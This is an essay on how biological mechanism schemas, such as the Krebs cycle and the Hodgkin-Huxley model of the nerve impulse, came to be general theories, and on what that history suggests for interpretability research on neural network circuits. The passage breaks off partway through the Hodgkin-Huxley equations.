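# How biological mechanism schemas became general theories, and which of the same conditions interpretability research has

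## What is a mechanism schema, and what makes one general?

A mechanism schema is an abstract description of how something works, with roles that different things can fill. Much of what biologists call theory takes this form. Examples include the accounts of how cells break down fuel (the Krebs cycle), how a nerve fibre carries an impulse (the action potential), how nerve cells pass signals to one another (synaptic transmission) and how cells make proteins. Each began with work on one tissue or cell extract, and biologists later found that it held across much of life. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, now ask whether their own findings, many of them from a single network, could generalize in the same way.

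One of the shortest schemas in biology is a diagram in James Watson's 1965 textbook *Molecular Biology of the Gene*. It shows DNA, RNA and protein in a row, with an arrow labelled "transcription" from DNA to RNA and another labelled "translation" from RNA to protein. A third arrow loops from DNA back to itself to represent duplication. The diagram doesn't specify any particular organism or gene.

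To use the diagram, a biologist puts a gene in the first place. For example, the human gene for beta-globin, one of the two kinds of protein chain in adult haemoglobin, has the bases CTG ACT CCT GAG GAG near its start. The cell transcribes this stretch into the RNA sequence CUG ACU CCU GAG GAG, since RNA has the base U where DNA has T. Ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins, move along the RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet specifies one amino acid, here leucine, threonine, proline, glutamate and glutamate. The completed diagram also yields predictions. If the middle base of the first GAG changes from A to T and everything else runs as usual, the chain should have valine in place of the first glutamate. People with sickle-cell disease carry this change.

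### Parts, activities and gaps

The vocabulary for describing such cases comes largely from a philosophy of science paper, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000). *Thinking about Mechanisms* defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from starting conditions to a finish. Entities are the parts, such as a strand of DNA or a ribosome, and activities are what the parts do, such as unwinding, bonding or diffusing. Organisation covers where the parts are and the order and speed of their activities. In a mechanism written as A→B→C, the arrows stand for activities, which provide most of the explanation. If nobody can name the activity an arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete.

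A schema, on their account, is a truncated description of a type of mechanism that one can fill in with known parts and activities. Filling it in for a particular case, as with beta-globin, is called instantiation. A description that nobody can fill in yet, because some parts or steps are unknown, is only a sketch. Their example is a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It showed the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and where in the cell protein forms, but no step that would put the amino acids in the right order. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, grades such gaps by colour. In a black box, both the component and its function are unknown. In a grey box, biologists know or suspect the function but cannot say what performs it. A schema consists of glass boxes, in which all the working parts are visible. The grading matters for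 generality because an empty box fits any organism, so a sketch can easily be mistaken for a general schema.

How far down a description of a mechanism must go depends on the field. Mechanisms nest inside one another. The opening of a sodium channel, a protein pore in the membrane of a nerve cell, is a step in depolarisation, the rise in the cell's internal voltage, and depolarisation is a step in the signalling between nerve cells. Machamer and colleagues say that a field "bottoms out" where it takes its lowest-level parts and activities as given. Molecular biologists stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and at a few activities such as fitting together, attracting, bonding and diffusing. They rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of the chemical bond. This stopping point is partly conventional and can move, but it is not arbitrary because, as Darden points out, anything much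 smaller or larger lacks the shapes and charges that the roles in these mechanisms require. The stopping point also affects what counts as the same mechanism. For example, it determines whether a biologist sees one mechanism or two when two tissues run the same reactions with slightly different enzymes.

### Abstraction and scope

It is tempting to think that a schema becomes general by shedding detail. Machamer and colleagues have a neat counterexample. In retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, the route to protein is

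RNA → DNA → RNA → protein.

In some other RNA viruses the diagram is RNA → protein. Both viral diagrams are as sparse as Watson's, but each holds only for certain viruses, while Watson's is nearly universal, holding for most protein synthesis in most species. Diagrams with about the same amount of detail can therefore differ greatly in the range of cases they cover.

Abstraction is how much a description leaves out, and scope is the range of cases it applies to. A biologist can make a description more abstract just by rewriting it, for instance by replacing a constant with a variable so that "this DNA sequence" becomes "any DNA sequence", but has to study organisms to find out its scope. Even a very abstract description may apply to only a single event. Darden places most biological schemas in what Kenneth Schaffner, another philosopher of biology, called the middle range, meaning that they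 hold for some subset of cases, as memory mechanisms in the hippocampus do for vertebrates.

Making a schema vaguer is an easy way to widen its scope. "A template leads to a product" covers Watson's diagram and both viral diagrams, but it also covers a printing press, and it gives a biologist no molecule to look for and no experiment to run. A claim that a schema is general therefore means little unless we know how much the schema still specifies.

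### Theories without universal laws

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science held that explaining an event meant deriving it from a law of nature and the circumstances. A strict law holds everywhere and always. Watson's diagram does not meet this standard, and nor does nearly everything else in biology. Biologists nonetheless use schemas for the purposes philosophers had assigned to laws. They use them to explain, predict and plan experiments, and revise them when a prediction fails. Machamer and colleagues therefore treat the theories of molecular biology as sets of schemas for DNA replication, protein synthesis and gene regulation, some wide in scope and others narrow.

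Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, doubt that a law would explain very much even if biologists had one. Their example is ATP, the molecule in which cells store the energy from food. A cell can make only a limited amount of ATP for the oxygen it uses. One could call this limit a law, but it only describes many cases at once and doesn't explain why the limit exists. The mechanism does explain it, since on the textbook account they use, the step that forms ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water. They also argue that researchers learn more from a failed test of a mechanism than from a failed test of a law, because it usually points to a particular component that behaves differently from what they supposed. Researchers can then reject that part of the schema and keep the rest.

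Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, disputes that mechanisms can do without laws. He agrees that strict laws are of no use here but defends a weaker kind, the pragmatic law, which he takes from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell. A pragmatic law is a generalisation that people can use to predict, explain or intervene. The regularity behind it needs only some stability, meaning that it persists over a range of conditions, and some strength, meaning that the outcome follows with some probability. Even a quite weak regularity can be useful, as in London's cholera epidemic of 1854. In the opening weeks, there were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied grossly polluted water, against 5 among those of a rival with sewage-free water. Most houses with the polluted supply had no deaths, but the link was still good enough to act on.

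Leuridan argues that mechanisms depend on such regularities at two levels. The mechanism as a whole must behave in a fairly stable way, and it can do so only if enough of its parts do too. He thinks regularities do not depend on mechanisms in turn. There could be basic regularities with no mechanism beneath them, and a researcher can establish that a drug works, say by a randomised trial, without knowing how.

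Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, answer that no mechanist ever denied that biologists look for regularities, but they do deny that every mechanism needs one. The machinery that releases transmitter from a nerve ending works perhaps one time in ten, and some mechanisms may run only once. Choosing a placebo and a sound way to randomise the trial already depends on beliefs about mechanisms.

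Their best argument concerns what happens when someone carries a result to a new case. Thomas Hunt Morgan worked out the chromosomal mechanism of heredity in laboratory fruit flies and expected it to hold in other species. Suppose one credits him with a pragmatic law. To call the regularity stable is to say that it holds elsewhere too. That gives no reason for expecting it to, and no means of telling which species will be exceptions. Knowledge of the mechanism offers at least a procedure. Craver and Kaiser take it from the philosopher Daniel Steel: compare the two mechanisms at the stages where they are most likely to differ, and skip the others. A match at a late bottleneck, for example, may let one ignore differences further upstream. The short cut is essential, because anyone who had to trace the whole mechanism in the new species would have no need to extrapolate. (Common descent supplies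 a separate reason to expect a match.)

Craver and Kaiser have the stronger argument about extrapolation, though they concede that none of this solves the general problem of induction. Part of Leuridan's point still holds. Andersen (2011), in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, usefully distinguishes laws, which describe regularities, from mechanisms, which explain them, so mechanisms are an alternative to laws but not to regularities. Craver and Kaiser resist her further claim that both sorts of explanation need stable regularities in nature, and definitions of mechanism have since moved towards their view. The "minimal" definition that many philosophers now use, given in the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), omits regularity so as to include mechanisms that work once or erratically. This matters little for the question of generality,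 because a mechanism that ran only once leaves nothing to generalise to.

### From one exemplar to many cases

A law begins with its scope, as in "for any body on which no force acts." A model of a mechanism usually has no such clause, so we need to explain how a description of one case comes to cover others.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that biologists generalize by working out one exemplar in detail and then comparing other cases with it. They often choose the exemplar for convenience. Physiologists studied the giant axon of the squid because its size made it easy to work with. Biochemists used cow hearts because slaughterhouses had plenty of them and heart muscle is rich in mitochondria, the compartments where animal cells make most of their ATP. Comparing other cases with the exemplar resembles how people use everyday categories. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that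 people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a chicken, and a chicken as more typical than a penguin. A checklist of defining features would not predict this grading. Mechanisms of protein synthesis in different organisms likewise resemble one another without being identical. When biologists find a variant, they describe what it has or lacks, perhaps a minor part, and how this affects the rest of the mechanism, rather than adding an exclusion clause to a law.

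Craver and Kaiser add that the generality of such a model depends on how widely people can apply it, not on what it depicts. A textbook diagram, for example, usually depicts a single representative mechanism.

The weak spot is the notion of similarity. Any two things are alike in endless respects, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen can only say that scientists seem to have an intuitive sense of which respects matter. A schema does somewhat better than intuition because it lists roles, so researchers can check whether something in a new case fills each role and does the same job there. But researchers usually pick the roles with one exemplar in view, and a preparation chosen for its size or price may have peculiarities that end up in the list.

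### Three directions of growth

A schema can expand to cover more species and tissues or more phenomena, or it can describe the cases it already covers with greater numerical precision. Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the others.

Extending a mechanism schema to more species and tissues means explaining the same phenomenon in new places. For example, a biochemist who knows how mitochondria from cow heart make ATP looks for the corresponding parts in cow liver, and then in other animals.

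Extending a schema to a new phenomenon is harder, and Darden describes an example from bacteria. The lac operon is a set of genes for enzymes that digest the sugar lactose. A repressor protein sits on the DNA beside these genes and keeps them off. When lactose is present, it binds the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor falls off the DNA and the genes become active. Without the details about lactose, this becomes an abstract schema in which a small molecule controls a repressor, and the repressor controls a set of genes. Biologists could then try this schema on the genes that bacteria use to make the amino acid tryptophan. They had to reverse one step, because tryptophan helps its repressor hold on to the DNA, which shuts the genes down when the cell already has tryptophan. Even then, some predictions were wrong. The tryptophan system also has a mechanism called attenuation,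 which finely adjusts the amount of enzyme and has no counterpart in the lactose case. The repressor schema fitted some other genes but not all, so its scope grew only to the middle range.

Making a schema more precise does not make it apply to more cases. In the schema for depolarisation, sodium channels open, sodium ions flow in, and the inside of the cell becomes less negative. Machamer and colleagues add rough figures, from about −70 millivolts at rest to a peak of about +50. A quantitative model would give the voltage at every moment and predict how it would change if the sodium concentration outside the cell changed. Such a model may fit one nerve fibre closely and be wrong about the next. But it makes the error visible, because a cell whose voltage rises at half the expected speed would contradict the model while still fitting the verbal schema.

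### Neural networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result, its activation. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network does its task well, so engineers can have a working network without knowing how it works. Interpretability researchers try to explain how it works by studying its internal parts. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a curved edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including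 the starting weights, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce networks with different weights.

A circuit traced in one network, like a mechanism known from one preparation, may be an instance of a schema with wide scope or a peculiarity of that network. Developers keep replacing their models, so if circuits do not carry over, researchers must start their analysis again each time. Molecular biologists can justifiably end their descriptions at molecules and ions, but interpretability researchers still argue over whether features are the right parts to stop at.

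## How did the Krebs cycle spread beyond pigeon muscle?

The Krebs cycle, also called the citric acid cycle or tricarboxylic acid cycle, is the series of reactions with which animal cells finish oxidising their food. In the early 1930s biochemists knew the main steps by which cells ferment sugar without oxygen, but very little about how cells oxidise it. Hans Krebs and William Johnson proposed the cycle in *Citric acid in intermediate metabolism in animal tissues* (1937), working mainly with minced pigeon muscle. In his Nobel lecture, *The citric acid cycle*, Krebs (1953) reported the same reactions in bacteria, plants and animals, and listed the organisms in which he still doubted that the cycle was the main route of oxidation.

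### The scheme of 1937

A cell first splits sugar into pyruvate, which has three carbon atoms. Pyruvate, or something made from it, joins oxaloacetate, an acid with four carbons, to form citrate, which has six. Enzymes then rearrange the citrate and strip it down (the numbers count carbon atoms):

citrate (6) → *cis*-aconitate (6) → isocitrate (6) → α-ketoglutarate (5) → succinate (4) → fumarate (4) → malate (4) → oxaloacetate (4)

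One carbon leaves as carbon dioxide between isocitrate and α-ketoglutarate, and another between α-ketoglutarate and succinate. Pyruvate loses its third carbon around the time it joins the cycle, so each turn burns the equivalent of one two-carbon molecule of acetic acid. At several steps, enzymes remove hydrogen, which the cell eventually combines with oxygen to make water. The last step restores the oxaloacetate, so the next pyruvate can join.

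Krebs and Johnson did not know exactly which substance combined with oxaloacetate. In Darden's classification, this was a grey box, because they could state the substance's role but not identify it.

### Why pigeon breast

Biochemists had worked out fermentation in cell-free extracts, but the oxidative reactions didn't work in them. Even mincing a tissue and suspending it in water soon stopped these reactions. By 1953 Krebs could explain why. Enzymes need small helper molecules called coenzymes. An intact cell keeps these apart from other enzymes that destroy them, but mincing the tissue mixes them together.

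In the mid-1930s Albert Szent-Györgyi, working in Szeged, Hungary, found that the pigeon's breast muscle, which powers its flight, kept much of its ability to oxidise even after mincing, though this ability still declined over time. The Scientist's *Nature rejects Krebs's paper, 1937* describes Krebs and a colleague watching the metabolic rate of a fresh mince fall over half an hour before they added a salt of citric acid.

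Biochemists chose pigeon breast muscle because it kept respiring after it was minced. Nobody had shown that it was typical of other tissues. If another tissue failed to show the cycle, they could not tell from the experiment alone whether it lacked the cycle or was just more easily damaged by mincing.

Parts of the scheme came from sources other than pigeons. Between 1906 and 1920, Torsten Thunberg tested more than 60 organic substances, mostly on muscle, and found that muscle rapidly oxidised several of the acids later included in the cycle. Carl Martius and Franz Knoop worked out the route from citrate to α-ketoglutarate using extracts of liver and of cucumber seeds. Krebs then had to check that the same reaction ran in muscle, and fast enough to matter.

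### Catalyst or fuel?

The first clue was that a little acid went a long way. Gozsy and Szent-Gyorgyi, in *Uber den Mechanismus der Hauptatmung des Taubenbrustmuskels*, a paper on how the pigeon's flight muscle respires, reported that minced muscle used oxygen faster when they added succinic or fumaric acid. The dull explanation was that the muscle was burning the acid. But there is a limit to how much oxygen this can account for. Burning fumaric acid completely takes three molecules of oxygen:

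C₄H₄O₄ + 3 O₂ → 4 CO₂ + 2 H₂O

Suppose someone adds 1 micromole of fumarate to minced muscle, and the muscle takes up 9 micromoles more oxygen than an untreated sample. Burning the fumarate can use at most 3 of these, so at least 6 must have gone into burning something else, which the fumarate helped the muscle burn. If the extra uptake had been only 2 micromoles, the muscle could have been burning just the fumarate, or the fumarate could have been helping it burn something else.

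Stare and Baumann (1936), in *The effect of fumarate on respiration*, found that adding very small quantities of fumarate to tissue raised its oxygen uptake by a multiple of the amount needed to oxidize the fumarate. They could still detect fumarate in the liquid afterwards, so it was acting as a catalyst.

This result did not establish a cycle like Krebs's, because Szent-Györgyi already had another explanation. He thought that the four-carbon acids carried hydrogen from food towards oxygen. Oxaloacetate would pick up hydrogen, turning into fumarate or succinate, then pass the hydrogen on and turn back into oxaloacetate. Such a carrier is also a catalyst, so a small amount can support a lot of respiration. His theory even covered the effect of malonate, which blocks the enzyme that turns succinate into fumarate. On his account, malonate stops respiration because the muscle runs out of fumarate.

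### What the cycle explained and the carrier theory did not

Early in 1937 the Sheffield laboratory found that citrate was also a catalyst. A hydrogen carrier running between oxaloacetate and succinate could not explain this, because it did not involve citrate. The laboratory then found that muscle readily made citrate when given oxaloacetate. Martius and Knoop had already shown how citrate breaks down, and Thunberg's generation had studied the four-carbon acids. The formation of citrate from oxaloacetate joined the two ends of this sequence into a loop.

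All the reactions of the cycle could occur in a tissue and still account for little of its respiration. If the cycle carries most of the respiration, every step must run fast enough to match the tissue's oxygen use. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen and sends two molecules of pyruvate into the cycle, so the cycle should turn once for every three molecules of oxygen. A mince burning only sugar and using 30 micromoles of oxygen an hour should therefore make and break down about 10 micromoles of citrate in that hour. Krebs reported that all the steps occurred in animal tissues at rates high enough for the main respiratory process. This rate requirement is much stronger than the presence of the enzymes, and it is the one that yeast later failed.

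Inhibitors supplied another kind of evidence. If an inhibitor blocks a step in a sequence, the substance just before that step should accumulate. Malonate resembles succinate closely enough to bind to succinate's enzyme, and when Krebs added malonate, citrate turned largely into succinate. Arsenite, which interferes with the oxidation of keto acids, let him show that α-ketoglutarate forms from citrate. Rudolph Peters later found that citrate accumulated in animals injected with fluoroacetate.

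The malonate block also gives a way to tell the two theories apart. With the step after succinate closed, the cycle becomes a one-way street. An added molecule of fumarate can still become malate and then oxaloacetate, join one pyruvate and pass round to succinate, where it gets stuck:

fumarate + pyruvate + 2 O₂ → succinate + 3 CO₂ + H₂O

Fumarate should therefore stop acting as a catalyst, and the tissue should need one new molecule of it for each pyruvate it burns. The succinate should also form by oxidation, whereas in Szent-Györgyi's theory it forms when oxaloacetate takes up hydrogen.

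Malonate slowed the respiration of all animal tissues, but Krebs took this only as independent proof that the succinate enzyme takes part in respiration. By itself, it is little evidence about the other steps. Inhibitors did have a practical advantage over the other methods, because they could be injected into a living animal. Succinate accumulated there too, so the reaction could not be an artefact of mincing the tissue.

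### From sugar to fats and proteins

Krebs and Johnson had offered the cycle as an account of how cells oxidise carbohydrate. Its first big extension was to other foods.

Much of the work on proteins was tracing what happens to each amino acid. In 1953 Krebs counted 13 common amino acids, out of about 20, whose carbon was known to enter the cycle. Some, such as glutamic and aspartic acid, need little change to enter it. Histidine, arginine and proline first become glutamic acid. The three leucines and two others yield acetyl coenzyme A, discussed below, and malic acid. The 13 together make up more than 75% of casein, the main protein in milk. The fate of most of the remaining amino acids was still unclear.

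It was harder to show that fats enter the cycle. Biochemists knew that cells shorten fatty acids by two carbons at a time, and in 1943 two groups reported that acetoacetate, a product of this breakdown, led tissues to form citrate when oxaloacetate was present. But oxaloacetate alone also produces plenty of citrate, so a larger yield with acetoacetate didn't show that any of its carbon had ended up in the citrate. From 1944 onwards, American researchers settled the question by using isotopes to follow particular carbon atoms from fatty acids and acetoacetate into the acids of the cycle.

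Meanwhile, the groups of Fritz Lipmann, Severo Ochoa and Feodor Lynen had shown that oxaloacetate combines with acetyl coenzyme A, a two-carbon fragment attached to a coenzyme. Cells make it from pyruvate and from the two-carbon pieces of fatty acids. This discovery made the schema both more specific and broader in scope. While the compound entering the cycle was known only as "pyruvate or a derivative", the cycle looked like the last stage of sugar breakdown. Once biochemists knew what the compound was, they could ask of any food whether cells had a way to make acetyl coenzyme A from it. Krebs estimated that higher organisms get about two-thirds of the energy in their food from this shared final pathway.

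### Negative results, and what Krebs did with them

Other laboratories repeated the crucial experiments on many animal materials. Krebs concluded that the cycle probably occurs in all respiring tissues of all animals, from protozoa (which biologists then counted as animals) to mammals. Some tissues had at first given negative results, which he attributed to membranes that kept the test substances out or to enzymes that the experimenter had damaged while handling the tissue.

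The argument is respectable because each excuse named a fault that someone could repair. Otherwise, excuses like these could defend almost any mechanism in almost any tissue. Researchers learned to separate a tissue quickly in a centrifuge near freezing point, which removed the destructive enzymes, and to add back the coenzymes lost with them. If the repaired tissues had stayed inactive, the excuse would have failed, but Krebs reported that researchers found the cycle wherever they managed to overcome the difficulty.

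Another negative result from these years was measured correctly but misinterpreted because of an assumption about symmetry. In 1941 biochemists gave pigeon liver labelled carbon dioxide and found the label at only one end of the α-ketoglutarate. Citrate is a symmetrical molecule, so many expected the label to appear at both ends if the carbon had passed through citrate, and they moved citrate from the main route to a side branch. In 1948 Alexander Ogston pointed out that an enzyme that binds citrate at three points can act differently on its two halves. His explanation was also a good one because it implied something new about citrate, which others confirmed the next year with labelled citrate that they had made with enzymes.

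Krebs's procedure was biased, because he looked for something wrong with the preparation when a result was negative but usually not when it was positive. His best protection against this was to require that the reactions run at adequate rates, even where all of them were present.

### Two cases left open

In 1953, the evidence for the cycle outside animals was mixed. Krebs accepted it as the main route of oxidation in bean and pea seedlings and in several quite different bacteria, including *Azotobacter* and *Rhodospirillum rubrum*. In these organisms, the steps ran fast enough for it to be the main route, and isotope experiments supported this. He did not accept it as the main route in baker's yeast or the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

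In yeast, the enzymes that oxidise malate and citrate reached at most 5–25% of the expected activity. In an isotope experiment, baker's yeast oxidised labelled acetate, but the four-carbon acids inside the cells stayed unlabelled. If the acetate had gone round the cycle, some of the label should have passed through them. Krebs recognised that a barrier within the cell might separate the acids of the cycle from the larger stock he had extracted. A similar explanation had worked for animal tissues, but nobody had yet got past the supposed barrier in yeast, and he called the matter an open problem.

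He also suggested that in some microbes the cycle might mainly supply building materials rather than energy. A growing cell needs α-ketoglutarate to make glutamic acid and other amino acids, as well as the pigments of blood and of the respiratory proteins.

In both cases, the evidence largely favoured the cycle. Swim and Krampitz (1954), in *Acetic Acid Oxidation by Escherichia coli*, presented evidence that the bacterium has one, and DeMoss and Swim (1957), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Tricarboxylic Acid Cycle in Baker's Yeast*, returned to the question of amounts. Internal barriers in yeast separate the mitochondria, where it oxidises acetyl coenzyme A, from the acids in the rest of the cell, and this separation probably explains much of the missing label. Pronk and colleagues, in a paper on yeast metabolism, describe the cycle operating when yeast grows by respiration. However, yeast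 growing on sugar relies fully on respiration only when the supply is limited and growth is slow, and it ferments when sugar is plentiful.

Whether *E. coli* has the Krebs cycle also depends on how it is living. It runs the full cycle when it grows on acetate with air. Without oxygen, it makes very little of the enzyme that acts on α-ketoglutarate, and the remaining reactions form two separate branches that supply building materials, much as Krebs had guessed.

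### Shortcuts, detours and reversals

The Krebs cycle alone cannot explain how cells grow on acetate. Each turn takes in two carbons and releases two, so it adds no oxaloacetate. A growing cell keeps removing acids from the cycle to build amino acids, so with acetate as its only carbon source it should soon run out. Kornberg and Krebs (1957), in *Synthesis of cell constituents from C2-units by a modified tricarboxylic acid cycle*, proposed the solution, now known as the glyoxylate cycle. One enzyme splits isocitrate into succinate and glyoxylate, a two-carbon acid. A second enzyme joins the glyoxylate to another acetyl group to make malate. This shortcut skips both steps that release carbon dioxide, so each turn gives the cell a net gain of one four-carbon acid from two acetates.

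A cell can run the shortcut and the full cycle together because they diverge only at isocitrate. *Determination of flux through the branch point of two metabolic cycles* (1984) describes how to measure the split in living *E. coli*. The method combines the pattern of carbon-13 in the cells' glutamate with the rates at which the cells take up food and make products, then calculates the flows through the reactions so that the amounts entering and leaving each compound balance.

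Some bacteria run the cycle backwards. In 1966 Michael Evans, Bob Buchanan and Daniel Arnon proposed this reductive cycle for a green sulphur bacterium. It uses energy to build acetyl groups from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, whereas the cycle in muscle releases energy. Most of the intermediates are the same, but a few steps are so hard to reverse that the bacterium uses different enzymes for them. For decades biochemists could identify the backward cycle by those enzymes. In 2018 two groups showed that certain heat-loving bacteria use the ordinary enzyme to reverse even the step that forms citrate, so biochemists can't always tell from a list of genes which way the cycle runs.

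For more than thirty years, biologists described the Krebs cycle in cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise as plants do, as incomplete because these bacteria lack the usual enzyme for processing α-ketoglutarate. In 2011 Shuyi Zhang and Donald Bryant found two other enzymes in a cyanobacterium that together turn α-ketoglutarate into succinate by a different route. The usual enzyme was indeed missing, but biologists had been wrong to conclude from this that the cycle was incomplete.

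### Nineteen genomes

In 1999 Martijn Huynen, Thomas Dandekar and Peer Bork looked for the cycle's genes in the 19 single-celled organisms with published genomes. They found a complete set in only five. These were yeast, *E. coli*, *Bacillus subtilis* and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and typhus. In most of the others the cycle had gaps, and in some it was missing altogether. The stretch from succinate to oxaloacetate was the best preserved and the stretch from citrate to α-ketoglutarate the worst. (The first two on the list are the organisms that Krebs had left open.)

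The 19 organisms were an unrepresentative sample, so the low count of five is weak evidence against a general theory. More than half of the 14 bacteria live in or on animals and cause disease. Such organisms take much of what they need from the host and tend to lose genes, and Huynen and colleagues thought that these losses explained the bacteria's incomplete cycles. Yeast was the only organism with a cell nucleus. The sample included no animals or plants, so the survey did not test the claim about respiring animal tissues.

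Sampling does not explain every gap, however. The other four organisms were free-living archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life, and all four had gaps in the cycle. Huynen and colleagues thought the common ancestor of this group had probably never had a complete cycle. The methane-producing species among them use part of it in reverse to make α-ketoglutarate. This sample was also lopsided, because all four came from one of the two main groups of archaea then known, and biochemists already had evidence of complete cycles in the other.

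A missing gene also doesn't prove that a step is missing. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* has no relative of the usual enzyme for the α-ketoglutarate step, but an unrelated enzyme catalyzes it. Biochemists had also measured weak activity for the malate step in this bacterium, though no known gene accounted for it. One of the 19 organisms surveyed in 1999 was a cyanobacterium, and its gap at α-ketoglutarate was of the kind that Zhang and Bryant later explained. They searched the cyanobacterial genomes available by 2011 and found the genes for the detour in all of them except two groups of marine species. They also found related genes in some methane-producing archaea. Later surveys have closed some of the gaps found in 1999, but not those of parasites such as *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has almost none of the cycle's genes.

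### When is it the same cycle?

The cyanobacterial detour uses two different enzymes, but acetyl groups still go in, carbon dioxide still comes out, and the cycle still regenerates its starting acid. A biologist can easily treat it as the muscle cycle with one section replaced.

The reductive cycle is a different mechanism from the muscle's cycle, even though they share most of their intermediates. It runs in the opposite direction, building acetyl groups from carbon dioxide rather than breaking them down for energy. The two branches in oxygen-starved *E. coli* differ even more from the muscle's cycle because they don't form a loop.

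This affects what a biochemist can predict. If she finds the enzyme that oxidizes succinate in a new bacterium, she can reasonably look for fumarate. But she can't assume that a trace of citrate will speed up the bacterium's respiration, or that malonate will stop it, until she knows that the cycle is closed, which way it runs and how much of the cell's metabolism passes through it. The individual reactions are found very widely, the closed cycle that burns acetyl groups less widely, and the cycle as a cell's main source of energy less widely still.

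When Krebs discussed yeast, he distinguished between whether the reactions occur and whether they serve to produce energy. He was less careful at the end of the same lecture. He had evidence that the reactions occur in representatives of all forms of life, but he described a shared "mechanism of energy production" and inferred from it that life in its present forms arose only once.

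## How did the squid axon model become a theory of excitable cells?

The theory of the nerve impulse spread as a set of equations, whereas the Krebs cycle spread as a list of reactions that biochemists could look for in each new tissue. The Cambridge physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to the giant axon of the squid in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), and cautioned that the equations, as they stood, applied to no other cell. Physiologists have since written similar equations for frog nerves, heart muscle, sea slug neurons and even a pond alga. They nearly always had to change the numbers, and sometimes the ions as well.

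### What happens in an action potential

An axon is the long fibre along which a nerve cell sends signals. At rest, its inside is 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the fluid outside. If a stimulus makes the inside less negative by more than a certain amount, the voltage rises past zero and drops back, within about a millisecond in a warm fibre. This swing, called the action potential, travels along the axon because current from the active stretch of membrane stimulates the next stretch.

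Until the late 1930s, many physiologists accepted Julius Bernstein's proposal that the membrane briefly lets every kind of ion through during an impulse. If so, the voltage across the membrane should collapse to about zero and go no further. But in 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside of the squid axon becomes positive during the impulse, reaching about +40 millivolts (Huxley, 2002, *From overshoot to voltage clamp*).

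A membrane that becomes permeable mainly to sodium would behave in this way. Sodium is plentiful outside the axon and scarce inside, so it diffuses in, carrying positive charge with it, until the inside is positive enough to stop the flow. The voltage at which the two tendencies balance is sodium's equilibrium potential, which the Nernst equation gives:

E<sub>Na</sub> = (RT/F) ln([Na] outside / [Na] inside)

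Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the charge on a mole of singly charged ions. At 20 °C, RT/F is about 25 millivolts. Textbooks usually give the sodium concentration as about 440 millimoles per litre outside the squid axon and 50 inside. The ratio is 8.8 and its natural logarithm is 2.17, so E<sub>Na</sub> is about +55 millivolts. For potassium, the concentrations are about 20 outside and 400 inside, so its equilibrium potential is about −76 millivolts. The resting voltage is therefore near potassium's equilibrium potential, and the peak of the impulse approaches sodium's. This calculation sets limits for the voltage but doesn't explain how fast the voltage moves between them or why it returns to rest.

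### Holding the voltage still

Timing is hard to study in a free-running impulse because the voltage alters the membrane's permeability, the permeability alters the flow of ions, and the flow of ions alters the voltage. The voltage clamp, which Kenneth Cole and George Marmont developed in the United States in the 1940s, breaks this loop by holding the voltage at a chosen value. The experimenter threads fine wires down the inside of the axon, which is possible because a squid's giant axon can be half a millimetre thick. One wire measures the voltage. An amplifier compares the reading with the chosen value and sends current through another wire to keep the voltage there. If sodium ions carry charge into the axon, the amplifier takes the same amount out, so its output records the ionic current.

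Hodgkin, Huxley and Bernard Katz used the clamp to raise the voltage suddenly and hold it at the new level. Current flowed into the axon for a millisecond or so, then outward for as long as they held the voltage. To find out which ions were responsible, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced most of the sodium in the seawater with choline, a positive ion that hardly crosses the membrane. The early inward current vanished, or reversed as sodium left the axon when there was very little sodium outside, while the late outward current stayed much the same. By comparing the records from before and after the replacement, they worked out the sodium current. Most of the remaining current was potassium.

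They could then work out each ion's conductance, a measure of how easily it crossed the membrane, by dividing its current by its driving force. The driving force is the gap between the actual voltage and the ion's equilibrium potential. For example, if 1.1 milliamps of sodium current cross a square centimetre of membrane at 0 millivolts, and the driving force is 55 millivolts, the conductance is 20 millisiemens. Sodium conductance rose quickly and then declined even though the voltage had not changed, which they called inactivation. Potassium conductance rose later and stayed up.

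### The equations

In the sign convention that physiologists use today, the main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub> m³h (V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub> n⁴ (V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub> (V − E<sub>L</sub>)

The equation tracks electric charge. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage V changes. I is current from elsewhere, such as a stimulating electrode or a neighbouring stretch of axon. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current of chloride and other ions. By Ohm's law, each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. The constants g<sub>Na</sub> and g<sub>K</sub> are the membrane's maximum sodium and potassium conductances, 120 and 36 millisiemens per square centimetre in the squid model. The leak conductance g<sub>L</sub> is fixed at only 0.3.

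The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. Each follows an equation of the same kind. For n, it is:

dn/dt = α<sub>n</sub> (1 − n) − β<sub>n</sub> n

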